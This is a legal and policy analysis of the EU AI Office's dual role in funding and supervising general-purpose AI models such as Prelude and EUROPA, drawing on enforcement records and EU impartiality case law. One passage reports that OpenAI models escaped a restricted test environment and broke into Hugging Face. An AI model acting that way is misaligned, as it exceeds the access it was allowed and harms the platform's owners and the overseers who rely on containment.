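The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* sets out. These authorities are national bodies that check whether products on sale are safe and lawful. EU product law lets them make unannounced inspections, which the AI Office cannot do when it supervises only a model. The right to complain is also broader for these systems than for models, because any person or organisation can complain about them.

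Prelude is only a model at present. If OpenEuroLLM put the further-trained version on a public chat website, OpenEuroLLM would probably be the provider of both the model and the chat system, and the AI Office would supervise both. If an unrelated company built a chatbot on Prelude, a national authority would normally supervise the chatbot, and the AI Office would still supervise the model.

The change could matter more for EUROPA. If its leader, Domyn, counts as the provider of the EUROPA model and builds its own products on it, the Commission will supervise many of those products as well as the model it chose to support. Before the Omnibus, national authorities could have shared that supervision.

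### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was close to the events. Some reports give the impression that the requests were sent later, because the Commission spoke about them on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

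The recipients include more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a spokesman cited in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission has not named them. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave some indication of how the Commission chose them. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Others had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, because they had not published the summary of training data or had not answered the Commission's earlier informal enquiries.

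Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

It is not publicly known whether any provider of a funded model was among the recipients. OpenEuroLLM probably was not, because Prelude was not yet public in August and the consortium had released only small reference models. A model with two billion parameters would need more than eight trillion training tokens to reach 10²³ operations. EUROPA had won its competition only two months earlier and had no finished model.

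The winners of the 2024 Large AI Grand Challenge are more likely candidates. Training a model with 30 billion parameters, the competition's minimum, passes 10²³ operations after about 560 billion tokens, a modest amount by current standards. Any winner that released such a model after 2 August 2025 without a summary would have fit Virkkunen's description of the companies the Commission contacted. Winners that kept their models private, as the competition's rules allowed, would probably not have had to publish a summary.

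Four months of enforcement is too short a time to show how the Commission treats models it has funded. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of starting to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but its early cases brought no fines in the first year. It would therefore be normal for even a strict supervisor to have issued no fines under the AI Act by December 2026.

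Prelude had been public for two days by 5 December. If the Commission never sends OpenEuroLLM a copyright request, that may simply be because the consortium published its summary on time. A better test would compare how the Commission responds to equally poor summaries from funded and unfunded developers, but outsiders cannot make that comparison while the recipients' names are secret.

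## Where do the two roles meet, and how could one distort the other?

The Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024, before the AI Act became law, to promote AI as well as supervise it. Both jobs draw on the same spending programme, and the officials who do them answer to the same superiors. There is no publicly known case of funding changing how the Commission supervised a model, so any account of how it might do so is an inference from the structure, the incentives and four months of enforcement.

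### The decision that created the AI Office

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the office in DG CNECT, under the department's annual management plan, which covers activities, expected results and resources. The officials who supervise models and those who fund models therefore work under the same plan.

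Article 2 gives the office the task of implementing and enforcing the AI Act. It also gives it other tasks, including support for the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems and applications" that help the EU's competitiveness and growth. These tasks are compatible on paper, because a system that breaks the Act is hardly trustworthy and the office has no mandate to promote it. They can conflict in practice because the office also does much of the work of judging whether the systems it is supposed to promote break the Act.

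The passage mentions systems and applications but not models. The Commission did mention models when it presented the office to the public in May 2024. According to EUbusiness' *EU's new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the office would help bring general-purpose models made in Europe and trained on EU supercomputers into new products across the economy. Prelude, which the consortium trained on Leonardo, fits that description.

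Under Article 8, DG CNECT supplies the office's permanent officials from its existing staff, and the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme pays for the office's other staff. Specific Objective 2 of Digital Europe, the part of the programme devoted to AI, covers the office's operating costs. It also funds OpenEuroLLM's grant of €20.65 million.

Documents show that both roles draw on the same source of money, but not how this affects what officials decide. Nothing in the decision ties the office's budget to the success of a funded project, so the office would keep its money if OpenEuroLLM failed. The overlap is more likely to affect officials when they plan spending, because within a fixed total, more money for testing models means less for grants.

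DG CNECT openly describes both roles in the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*: "We support, fund and regulate digital and frontier technologies."

### Which units fund and which enforce

The Commission created the AI Office by restructuring an existing part of DG CNECT, Directorate A, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024). Lucilla Sioli, who became its head, had been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, as Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reports. Supervision therefore began in a directorate that already had ties to the industry it was to supervise.

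The European Commission says the office had five units in 2024 and now has six. The descriptions below come from EUbusiness, except for the newest unit, whose role is inferred from its name.

| AI Office unit | Work | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funds research and development; coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative to develop models and build them into products | Funding |
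| Regulation and Compliance | Coordinates how the Act is applied; contributes to investigations and administers sanctions | Enforcement |
| AI Safety | Identifies the systemic risks of very capable models and works on ways to test them | Enforcement |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Oversees the EU's AI strategy, monitors investment and encourages businesses to use AI | Promotion |
| AI for Societal Good | Runs international work on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Promotion |
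| AI in Health and Life Science | Added after 2024 | Probably promotion |

OpenEuroLLM's grant does not fit neatly into this table. DG CNECT manages the call behind it through unit R.5, whose code places it outside Directorate A. The AI Office's funding unit, or its predecessor, may have helped design the call, since AI research is its field, but that is a guess. The people who supervise Prelude probably don't work closely with those who handle its grant.

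Their reporting lines still meet. EU Matrix, a directory of EU officials, lists the Regulation and Compliance unit (A.2) under the AI Office, which is part of DG CNECT, and the supercomputing unit (C.1) under a separate directorate of the same department. For OpenEuroLLM's grant and DG CNECT's supercomputing policy, the lowest-ranking official in charge of both funding and enforcement is therefore the director-general. Roberto Viola has held that post since 2015, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*.

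For AI research, the reporting lines for funding and supervision meet one level lower, under Lucilla Sioli. According to her Innovative Health Initiative biography, she is responsible for both implementing the AI Act and coordinating AI research and innovation. She would therefore be responsible for both a funding project run by the Excellence unit and an investigation run by Regulation and Compliance.

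The director-general answers to Virkkunen, who speaks for the Commission on enforcement and also welcomed the choice of EUROPA. The commissioners, acting together as the College, are above her and adopt the Commission's formal decisions unless they have delegated them. If a grant manager and an investigator disagreed about a model, anyone who could settle the dispute would be responsible for more than enforcement.

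The AI Office also presents the two kinds of work together in public. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it reported on both its enforcement and its innovation work at a meeting of the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of outside interests, on 16 November 2026. This shows that the people who deal with the office do not meet a separate regulator, though it does not prove bias.

### How many people do each job

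The AI Office has more than 140 staff, and over 40 of them work in the AI Safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Other counts are slightly lower. In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people, and the European Commission gives the whole office "more than 125". On those figures, too, the unit makes up just under 30 per cent of the office. None of these sources gives a separate number for Regulation and Compliance, so it is uncertain what share of all staff work on enforcement.

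The safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission filled the post in December 2025. The office's lead scientific adviser, who supports model testing, arrived even later. Mätzler mentions the adviser's appointment among the steps that accompanied the start of enforcement.

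### Leniency towards a flagship project

Because the Act seldom requires the Commission to take action, an official who wanted to protect a funded model could do so by not pursuing a suspicion about it, and would rarely have to make an indefensible decision.

The Commission has given its officials reasons to hope that the projects it funds succeed. OpenEuroLLM received an early STEP Seal and was the first AI project to receive strategic access to several EuroHPC centres, and Virkkunen has praised EUROPA. Officials could infer that their superiors would welcome good news about these projects, even if nobody told them so. The awards and praise are documented, but their effect on officials is inferred.

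However, a unit of about 40 people should focus on the most capable models and ignore one as small and open as Prelude most of the time, whether its funding was public or private. This is a good defence of the Commission, but it also makes favouritism hard to detect, because outsiders cannot tell whether the unit is neglecting a model for good reasons or bad ones. It would not excuse inaction on a EUROPA model above the systemic-risk threshold.

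There is better evidence that economic aims soften enforcement in general. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. But slow enforcement helps OpenAI and Google at least as much as a university consortium. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, found the office's approach "very cooperative" before August 2026. If the Commission is lenient with all providers, no separate explanation is needed for its leniency towards Prelude.

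### A grant review that comes before an investigation

OpenEuroLLM has promised models that comply with EU rules. If DG CNECT approved a model and its documentation under the grant, and the AI Office later found the copyright policy inadequate, DG CNECT would have to explain why it had paid for the work. The consortium would surely cite the approval in its defence.

Legally, approval of a grant report would prove little about whether Prelude complies with the Act, since the grant agreement and the Act set different tests. Under the EU's standard grant agreement, approving a report does not count as recognising that its contents are compliant or correct. The Commission could therefore pay for Prelude and later find fault with it without contradicting itself.

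A finding against a model the Commission funded would still be embarrassing, and officials can avoid that by not looking too closely. The strength of this pressure depends partly on timing. OpenEuroLLM's training report for regulatory compliance is not due until January 2028. If the AI Office examines Prelude in 2027, its findings cannot contradict an approval of that report, and the grant reviewers will have its view to consider. If it waits until the project has ended and the final payment has been made, a finding against the model would be more awkward.

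### Rules written with grantees in mind

A supervisor can also favour a model by writing rules that suit it. The 2024 Decision tasks the AI Office with preparing guidelines, helping to draft further legislation and encouraging codes of practice. It also requires the office to set up a forum for cooperation with open-source developers. Most of the models the Commission funds are open, so its grantees are likely to be well represented in such discussions.

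The rules so far give little support to the suspicion. Parliament and the member states adopted the open-source exemption, and any developer that meets its conditions can use it. The AI Office did not widen the exemption when it wrote the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Commercial interests also take part in the drafting. In April 2026, the technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) asked for "significant improvements" to the draft regulation on model evaluations and fines.

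Grantees are unhappy with copyright law. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) draws on eight interviews with people from European projects, including OpenEuroLLM. The interviewees described unclear copyright rules as their biggest legal problem. If the Commission has been shaping the rules to help its grantees, it has had little success.

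A harder conflict between the two roles may arise over copyright. Interviewees wanted the EU to widen its copyright exception for scientific research to cover open-source AI development funded by public grants. There is a reasonable case for this, since the public would get the resulting models for free. But if the Commission proposed the change, it would be relaxing the law for projects it funds, and publishers would have good reason to ask whether it was acting as funder or supervisor.

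### Enforcement against commercial rivals

The Commission could also help a funded model by supervising its competitors more strictly. DG CNECT's stated aim is "European independence in strategic digital technologies", and the strongest models on the European market are American. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk. Someone determined to find a motive could note that it had chosen EUROPA five months earlier to build a European rival.

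The facts suggest a simpler explanation, that the Commission was responding to a security incident. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. A regulator with no funding programme would have asked the same questions. The first round of requests, in August, also went to European companies.

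Supporters of strict enforcement sometimes strengthen the suspicion that it is meant to favour European companies. In an open letter, three civil society organisations, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, urged EU leaders to fully enforce the rules for the most advanced models. Their main argument was about dangerous capabilities, but according to Uuk, they added that enforcement would benefit European companies. That may well be true, and it doesn't invalidate the safety argument, but an American company facing a fine would still quote it as evidence of favouritism.

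The complaint would become serious if a European-funded model caused an incident of similar gravity and the Commission asked no questions about it. No funded model is yet capable enough for anyone to make the comparison.

### Severity to prove neutrality

Officials who expect accusations of favouritism may overcorrect, and Prelude would be a tempting model to investigate to show their impartiality. It is so open that an investigator would not have to fight for access, and a university-led project is less likely than a large company to contest every step in court. Both points are inferences, and the one about access applies to any open model, whether or not the EU paid for it.

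An excessive fine would be unlikely to stand, because Article 101 requires proportionality and lets the Court of Justice reduce the penalty. The Commission has also promised all providers a "collaborative, staged and proportionate" approach, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. Any enforcement against OpenEuroLLM would probably begin with a letter.

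These protections work best against a harsh final decision and do less to constrain whom officials choose to investigate. A long investigation would take up the time of a small legal and technical team, and companies might hesitate to build on Prelude until the investigation ended. If officials opened it mainly to look impartial, the consortium would have suffered this harm because of its public funding, even if it was never fined.

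### Competition for staff and money

Funding and supervision compete for staff inside DG CNECT, and the director-general has to divide people between them every year, whether or not any funded model is under suspicion. Article 8 of the decision requires the department to find the office's officials among people it already employs.

The amounts are small enough that choices about how to spend them matter. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites €46.5 million in funding for the office and compares this with the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with. OpenEuroLLM's grant alone equals 44 per cent of the €46.5 million. That percentage is only a rough comparison, because the grant covers three years and the two sums pay for different things.

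Voss has argued that the safety and compliance units should have at least 200 people between them. The whole office now has about 140, according to Virkkunen. In the autumn of 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. It seems to have missed that target or lost other staff.

Grants do not seem to have caused the staff shortage, however. Transformer attributes it to low pay compared with AI companies, slow procedures, the requirement that staff be EU citizens, and pressure to balance nationalities. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading companies can earn seven figures. An office with no funding role would face the same difficulties if it followed the same personnel rules. It would also have to compete for money, but in a different part of the EU budget.

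The current arrangement has an advantage, because DG CNECT can move an expert from a funding unit to an enforcement unit faster than it can recruit one. But that expert might then be in charge of judging a project they helped choose.

### The benefits of keeping the roles together

Stieffatre reports in *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* that a senior European official defended the office's organisation by saying it would improve the analysis of EU funding and political coordination, as the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, had recommended. The official was talking about better spending, which is different from better supervision. Three further benefits bear directly on supervision.

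The two roles meet most obviously in technical knowledge. Officials who follow OpenEuroLLM see how a developer collects data, what goes wrong during training and what compliance costs. This should help them recognise an implausible answer from another provider. But the AI Office seems to acquire its most specialised knowledge by hiring. According to Transformer, early recruits to its AI Safety unit included people from Oxford, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. The models in the projects it funds are also smaller than the ones it worries about most.

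Early access may be more valuable. A funder can ask for progress reports long before a model's release, whereas the Act generally exempts tests done before then. That exemption is why the escape of OpenAI's models fell into what Uuk describes as a murky area for enforcement. Early access adds little for Prelude now, because the consortium publishes almost everything. It could add a great deal for EUROPA if the project's terms included safety tests during training, because the Commission could then learn about a dangerous capability while there was still time to delay publication.

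Conditions on funding also give the Commission leverage it lacks with other providers, though the threat to withhold money from OpenEuroLLM is weak because most of the grant is paid early. Computing time gives stronger leverage, because a developer uses it month by month and the funders can stop it. A warning that EUROPA might lose its processors in the middle of training would probably get faster results than a fine three years later.

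The benefits of combining funding and supervision depend on officials sharing information between the two roles and being willing to act on it. An official who learns of a problem through a grant can alert the investigators or help the consortium fix it privately, leaving no record. The second option may be sensible for a minor defect, but it could also give a funded provider private warnings that its competitors do not get. The benefits also may not require a single chain of command, since separate bodies can share reports and technical staff.

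### A hypothetical complaint about copyright

Suppose that in 2027 a small company builds a writing assistant on Prelude and sells it to publishers. One customer finds that Prelude's training data contains articles from its website. The site's terms of use forbid text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of text), but its robots.txt file does not. This file tells automated programs which pages they may collect. The small company complains to the AI Office that OpenEuroLLM's copyright policy fails to respect such terms. The complaint is invented, but the consortium's data practices described below are real.

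The company can use the channel for downstream providers, which covers complaints about copyright policies, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The publisher could not use that channel. The table shows how the complaint moves through the Commission. The roles of the Court, the Commission and the granting authority are documented, but the division of work between units is partly inferred from the units' descriptions.

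| Step | Who decides | Stake in the funded project |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue the complaint or leave it | Probably the Regulation and Compliance unit | No known part in the grant, but the unit's director also coordinates AI research funding |
| Ask the consortium for information | The Commission, probably through the same unit with its director's approval | The same, with more at stake because the case becomes formal |
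| Judge the copyright policy | The AI Office | A strict view could expose a fault in the Commission's own funding conditions |
| Reduce the grant or leave it alone | DG CNECT as granting authority, probably on advice from R.5 | Responsible for the project's results and for earlier payments |
| Request a correction or impose a fine | The Commission; a major decision would probably pass through Viola and Virkkunen to the College | Each level is responsible for both funding and enforcement |
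| Review a fine | The Court of Justice | None |

The consortium would have a reasonable answer to a request for information. According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski, it uses existing collections of web pages and assumes that training falls under Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. This exception lets research organisations mine texts they can lawfully access, and publishers cannot opt out of it. The consortium still tries to avoid texts whose owners have opted out. It relies largely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that follows robots.txt, and it removed blocked sites from some of its older data.

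The company would reply that Article 4, not Article 3, is the right exception because anyone may use Prelude commercially. Article 4 lets anyone mine texts, including for commercial purposes, but allows publishers to opt out. The company would argue that the publisher's terms of use count as an opt-out. Lawyers disagree about both claims. Several European projects run by research institutions follow Article 4 to be safe, and it is not settled whether an opt-out written in ordinary prose is valid.

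The Commission's two roles conflict here because Digital Europe funding requires the commercial use that weakens the consortium's defence. One interviewee in the study said this requirement was why a project had to follow Article 4. The consortium also relied on existing collections, largely because the project's budget had no money for buying licences or collecting web pages independently. If the AI Office accepted the company's argument, it would in effect find that the Commission had required commercial use without paying for the data work this use requires. Other projects under the programme might have the same problem.

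A decision for the consortium would be awkward too. It would favour Digital Europe's grantees over publishers, and DG CNECT, which supports those grantees, says that it also helps to fund the creative sector. The AI Office could narrow the question, since under Recital 108 of the Act it should not check the training data work by work. It might ask only whether the consortium has a serious policy and follows it, and leave the meaning of Articles 3 and 4 to the courts. That would be a defensible reading of its task, and the Commission would also avoid ruling on its own grant conditions.

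If the office did find a defect, the least demanding remedy would be a better filter for the next model, but another interviewee told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that searching for opt-outs written in prose would use a significant part of a project's computing budget. The consortium would probably ask for more computing time, and the Commission would help decide on that request as a member of EuroHPC's governing board.

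If a case might end in a fine, the consortium could see the file and respond in writing to the preliminary findings, under the rules summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Court is the only decision-maker in the table with no stake in the project, but it could review a fine only if the Commission had imposed one. If the Regulation and Compliance unit set the complaint aside at the start because it had more urgent work, the company would have no fine to challenge and no easy way to find out whether the grant had influenced that choice.

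## Does EU law allow one institution to fund and supervise?

EU law allows one institution to fund and supervise. Article 17(1) of the Treaty on European Union makes the Commission responsible for both spending programmes and the application of EU law. A court is therefore very unlikely to bar the Commission from supervising model providers on the ground that it finances some of them. But the law restricts how the Commission handles individual cases. The Court of Justice has annulled a decision because the way experts prepared it left reasonable doubt about bias, although nobody had proved that there was bias.

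### The right to impartial handling

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to be treated impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time by the EU's institutions and bodies. Companies can rely on it too. The Charter has the same rank as the treaties, so it binds the Commission even where a regulation such as the AI Act does not mention impartiality.

The Court divides this right into two parts. The first, subjective impartiality, means that nobody responsible for a matter may show bias or personal prejudice. A company that alleges such bias needs evidence about a particular person, such as a message in which an investigator decides the outcome before reading the file. Virkkunen's public praise for EUROPA would hardly be enough, since she was talking about the project's promise, not about whether it or any competitor complied with the AI Act.

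Objective impartiality concerns an institution's arrangements, which must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. Even a fair-minded official can fail this test by holding a combination of posts that raises such doubt. The duty covers every circumstance that an official should expect outsiders to see as a possible threat to the official's independence, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 27 March 2019* (2019), better known as August Wolff.

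The EU courts apply this test to ordinary decisions. According to *Staff Matters 37* (2026), a newsletter from the EU staff union Union Syndicale, the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, annulled an official's appraisal report for 2021 because the EU's diplomatic service had not organised the appraisal in a way that sufficiently guaranteed the reporting officer's impartiality. *Staff Matters 33* (2026) reports that the General Court found another breach of objective impartiality in October 2025.

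In both parts of the test, the usual suspect is a person. The Court has been much more tolerant of conflicts of roles.

### Otis: the Commission as enforcer and claimant

In 2007 the Commission fined four manufacturers of lifts and escalators (Otis, Kone, Schindler and ThyssenKrupp) more than €990 million for sharing markets and fixing prices. EU institutions had bought equipment from these companies for their own buildings. In 2008 the Commission, acting for the EU, sued them in a Brussels court for a provisional €7.1 million in damages.

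The companies objected that the Commission was acting as judge in its own case. A national court may not contradict a Commission decision that a cartel existed, so the Commission had already decided part of the claim it was bringing. According to the Brussels court, the same commissioner was responsible for the fine and the lawsuit.

In *Europese Gemeenschap v Otis NV* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the objection. The companies could challenge the Commission's decision before the EU courts, which examine both law and facts and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Brussels court was also free to decide whether the EU had suffered a loss and whether the cartel had caused it.

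The companies also argued that the Commission had an unfair advantage because it could use what it had learned as an investigator. The Commission replied that the offices preparing the lawsuit, which managed its buildings, had used only the public version of the decision and had no privileged access to the competition department's confidential file. EU competition law also forbids using information from an investigation for other purposes. The Court found these safeguards sufficient, even though the full College of Commissioners had taken both the competition decision and the decision to sue.

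Otis suggests that a provider would struggle to challenge a Commission fine on the ground that the Commission sponsors its rival. The Court has the same full power over fines under the AI Act, and the judges in Otis did not object to a shared chain of command up to the College. But they could point to separate offices and legal restrictions on the use of the file. DG CNECT would need to show similar safeguards if it used an investigation of a commercial provider to inform its support for a competing project.

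Otis is even less help to someone who believes that the Commission spared a model it had funded from enforcement. The Court was reassured because the Commission's decisions could be reviewed, which matters much less if the Commission decides nothing.

### Ziegler: the Commission as a victim

Ziegler, a removal company, took part in a cartel for international removals in Belgium. The cartel used "cover quotes", sham offers from firms that did not want the job, to make the customer's choice look competitive. Commission staff were among the customers. When the Commission fined Ziegler, the company replied that the Commission was a victim of the cartel and that some of its officials had asked for cover quotes.

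The General Court dismissed this complaint partly because Ziegler had not shown that any bias had affected the decision. That reason addressed subjective impartiality, but Ziegler had complained about objective impartiality. On appeal in 2013, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered objective impartiality and still rejected the complaint. The Court reasoned that if being a possible victim disqualified the Commission, it could not investigate any cartel that harmed the EU's finances, although the treaties assign it that task. The fact that the competition department and the staff who administered removals belonged to one organisation also could not "of itself" call impartiality into question. The Court again pointed to judicial review.

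A provider that argued only from DG CNECT's organisation chart would therefore probably lose. It could distinguish its case, however, because the Commission's duty to enforce competition law comes from the treaties, while its power over model providers comes from an ordinary regulation. The legislature might have given that power to another body, within the limits on delegating powers to agencies. This makes it harder to argue that the Commission must accept the conflict because nobody else may do the work.

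Funding and enforcement are also closer together in the AI Office, where one director is responsible for both AI research funding and the unit that prepares sanctions. Nobody in the competition department had a professional stake in the price of moving an official's furniture. The words "of itself" leave room for a court to consider such facts, but no judgment yet indicates how close the two functions can be.

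Ziegler also concerned pressure towards severity, because a victim wants the culprit punished. A sponsor may want leniency for its own project. A third party who complained of leniency could point out that Ziegler did not deal with that danger, but would still need a decision to challenge.

### August Wolff: doubt about one rapporteur

The company Dr. August Wolff sold an estradiol cream for menopausal women. In 2005 the German medicines authority refused to renew the cream's authorisation, and the company went to court. In 2012, while the case was pending, Germany referred the cream to the expert committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU. The committee appointed an employee of the German authority as chief rapporteur, the member who leads the preparation of its opinion. In 2014 the Commission followed the opinion and limited treatment to a single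 four-week course.

The company argued that the rapporteur's two positions were enough to cast doubt on the procedure, whatever she had done. The Commission answered that she was one of four rapporteurs and that EU law forbade Germany to give her instructions incompatible with her task. The General Court sided with the Commission.

In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that judgment. The German and European procedures had the same purpose of deciding on a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy. The rapporteur's employer had already refused the cream and was defending the refusal in court, so outsiders could reasonably suspect it of using the referral to pursue its own interests. The company did not have to prove bias. This apparent lack of impartiality also made the Commission's decision unlawful, although the Commission had not appointed the rapporteur, and the Court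 annulled it for the appellants' products.

After they won, the EMA repeated its review and stood by its original recommendation to limit how long patients use the cream, as Pink Sheet's *EMA Stands Firm On Estradiol Cream Safety Measure After Doubts Over Impartiality* reports. A breach of impartiality entitles a company to a new procedure, but the outcome may well be the same.

A later case went further. D & A Pharma had applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, and the EMA's committee consulted a group of experts before giving an unfavourable opinion. One of the experts was the principal investigator in a trial of AD 04, another treatment for the same condition. The General Court saw no problem with this, partly because the experts had reached their conclusions together and the company could not identify a biased statement.

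In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union set that judgment aside. It reasoned that a collective opinion does not cure one member's conflict of interest, because each member may influence the discussion, and that a company cannot produce evidence of what was said in a confidential discussion. The Court added that the EMA may not weaken its rules merely to have more experts to choose from. This last point could matter in AI, where many of the people able to evaluate an advanced model have worked for a company that makes one.

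The doctrine has limits. In *Germany and Estonia v Pharma Mar and Commission* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Court, in finding fault with a European Medicines Agency procedure, had wrongly treated experts from a university hospital as if they were employees of a pharmaceutical company. By analogy, working at a university would not by itself make a computer scientist a competitor of every company that sells a model.

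### A fine for the rival, or none for the funded model

If the Commission fined a company whose model competes with EUROPA, the company's best argument would be that particular people involved in the case had a conflict of interest. For example, if an outside evaluator worked for Domyn, the judgment on Hopveus would apply almost directly, because Domyn could profit from a finding against the company. The Court would ask whether customers could treat the two models as alternatives. That is plausible for EUROPA and a commercial model of similar strength, but much less so for Prelude 9B.

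It would be harder to challenge an official who had helped to choose EUROPA and later investigated its rival. In *August Wolff*, the rapporteur's employer had already taken a position on the same product, whereas choosing EUROPA involves no judgement on whether anyone else's model complies with the AI Act. In *Spain v Council* (2017), officials who had taken part in earlier visits to check Spain's statistics later joined an investigation that led to a fine. The Court of Justice rejected a complaint about this because the two procedures had different purposes. The Commission would make the same argument about a grant competition and an investigation, and would have a good chance of succeeding.

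August Wolff fits better if the funded provider is under investigation. If an official had refused OpenEuroLLM a payment because of its copyright policy and then led the AI Office's investigation of that policy, outsiders could easily think the official was defending the earlier decision. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge makes such an overlap more likely because it requires "full alignment" with the AI Act. The Commission can avoid this problem simply by assigning different people to the two tasks.

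All of these judgments are a poor fit for someone who thinks the Commission has spared a model it funded. The claimants in August Wolff and Hopveus and the companies in Otis and Ziegler all had decisions against them. In August Wolff the Court described each body's duty in terms of a procedure that may end in a decision adversely affecting a party. A publisher who hears nothing about Prelude's training data has no obvious decision of that kind to challenge. The company that lodged a complaint could say that the complaint is its own affair under Article 41, but it would still have to find a route to court, and those routes are narrow when an authority has not acted. EU law thus gives more protection against excessive severity than against favouritism, although most people would suspect a sponsor of favouritism.

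### What the Union demands of national supervisors

The EU is stricter about how Member States organise supervision. Under Article 70 of the AI Act, each state must designate authorities to enforce the rules for AI systems, and these authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Their members must also avoid anything incompatible with their duties.

The rule does not require a separate legal entity, and a ministry that funds AI may house the supervisor as long as the supervisor acts independently. Spain, for example, set up its AI supervisor in 2023 as an agency attached to the ministry in charge of digital policy.

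Telecommunications law goes further. Article 6 of the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, requires national regulators to be legally distinct from, and functionally independent of, companies that supply networks, equipment or services. A state that owns or controls such a company must also keep regulation structurally separate from its activities as owner. The rule dates from the break-up of the state telephone monopolies, when a government that still owned the old monopoly had a strong incentive to regulate it leniently.

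If the EU applied the same article to itself, the Commission would probably comply, because OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA are legally distinct from it and it neither owns nor controls them. The article's duty of structural separation concerns ownership, so a government may subsidise a rural broadband network without triggering it.

Nuclear law comes closer to the Commission's situation. Under Article 5 of Directive 2009/71/Euratom, a nuclear safety regulator must be functionally separate from any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy, even if that body owns no reactor. The EU strengthened this rule in 2014, after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where the regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A regulator may no longer seek or take instructions from a promoting body in its regulatory work, and it must have its own suitable budget, enough qualified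 staff and procedures for conflicts of interest.

The AI Office would have difficulty meeting the nuclear standard, because its promotion and enforcement units share a director and a source of money. Combining promotion with supervision may be less dangerous for AI, including Prelude, than for nuclear reactors. But the nuclear rule shows that the EU can write a separation duty that covers promotion as well as ownership when it thinks the risk is serious enough.

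The Commission itself has argued for strict independence in court. It sued Germany because German states oversaw the authorities that enforced data protection law against private companies. In Commission v Germany (2010), the Court of Justice ruled the arrangement unlawful. It observed that a state government might favour companies that were economically important to its region, and held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to hinder independent supervision. The judgment depended on a directive that required "complete independence", a phrase missing from Article 70 of the AI Act. The Court's concern would still apply to a commissioner responsible for both a European champion and its supervision.

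| Supervisor | Main provision | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| National AI authorities | AI Act, Article 70 | Independent, impartial and unbiased use of powers |
| National telecoms regulators | European Electronic Communications Code, Article 6 | Legal and functional independence from suppliers; structural separation from state ownership |
| National nuclear regulators | Directive 2009/71/Euratom, Article 5, as amended | Functional separation from promotion and use; no instructions from promoters; own budget |
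| The Commission, for general-purpose AI models | AI Act, Articles 64 and 88, as amended | Supervision through the AI Office; adequate resources; no clause on independence or separation |

### Bodies that compete and regulate

Competition law has another separation principle that at first looks more promising for a rival of a funded model. RTT, the Belgian state telephone company, ran the public network and sold telephones. It also set the technical requirements for telephones and decided which ones customers could connect to the network. GB-Inno-BM, a retailer, sold cheaper telephones that RTT had not approved, and RTT took it to court.

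In RTT v GB-Inno-BM (1991), the Court of Justice held that a state may not let a company that sells equipment decide which competing equipment may be connected to the network. An independent body had to set the requirements, check compliance and grant approvals. RTT, the company in the case, argued that the arrangement could be unlawful only if RTT had actually discriminated against competitors. The Court disagreed, because the power itself gave RTT an obvious advantage.

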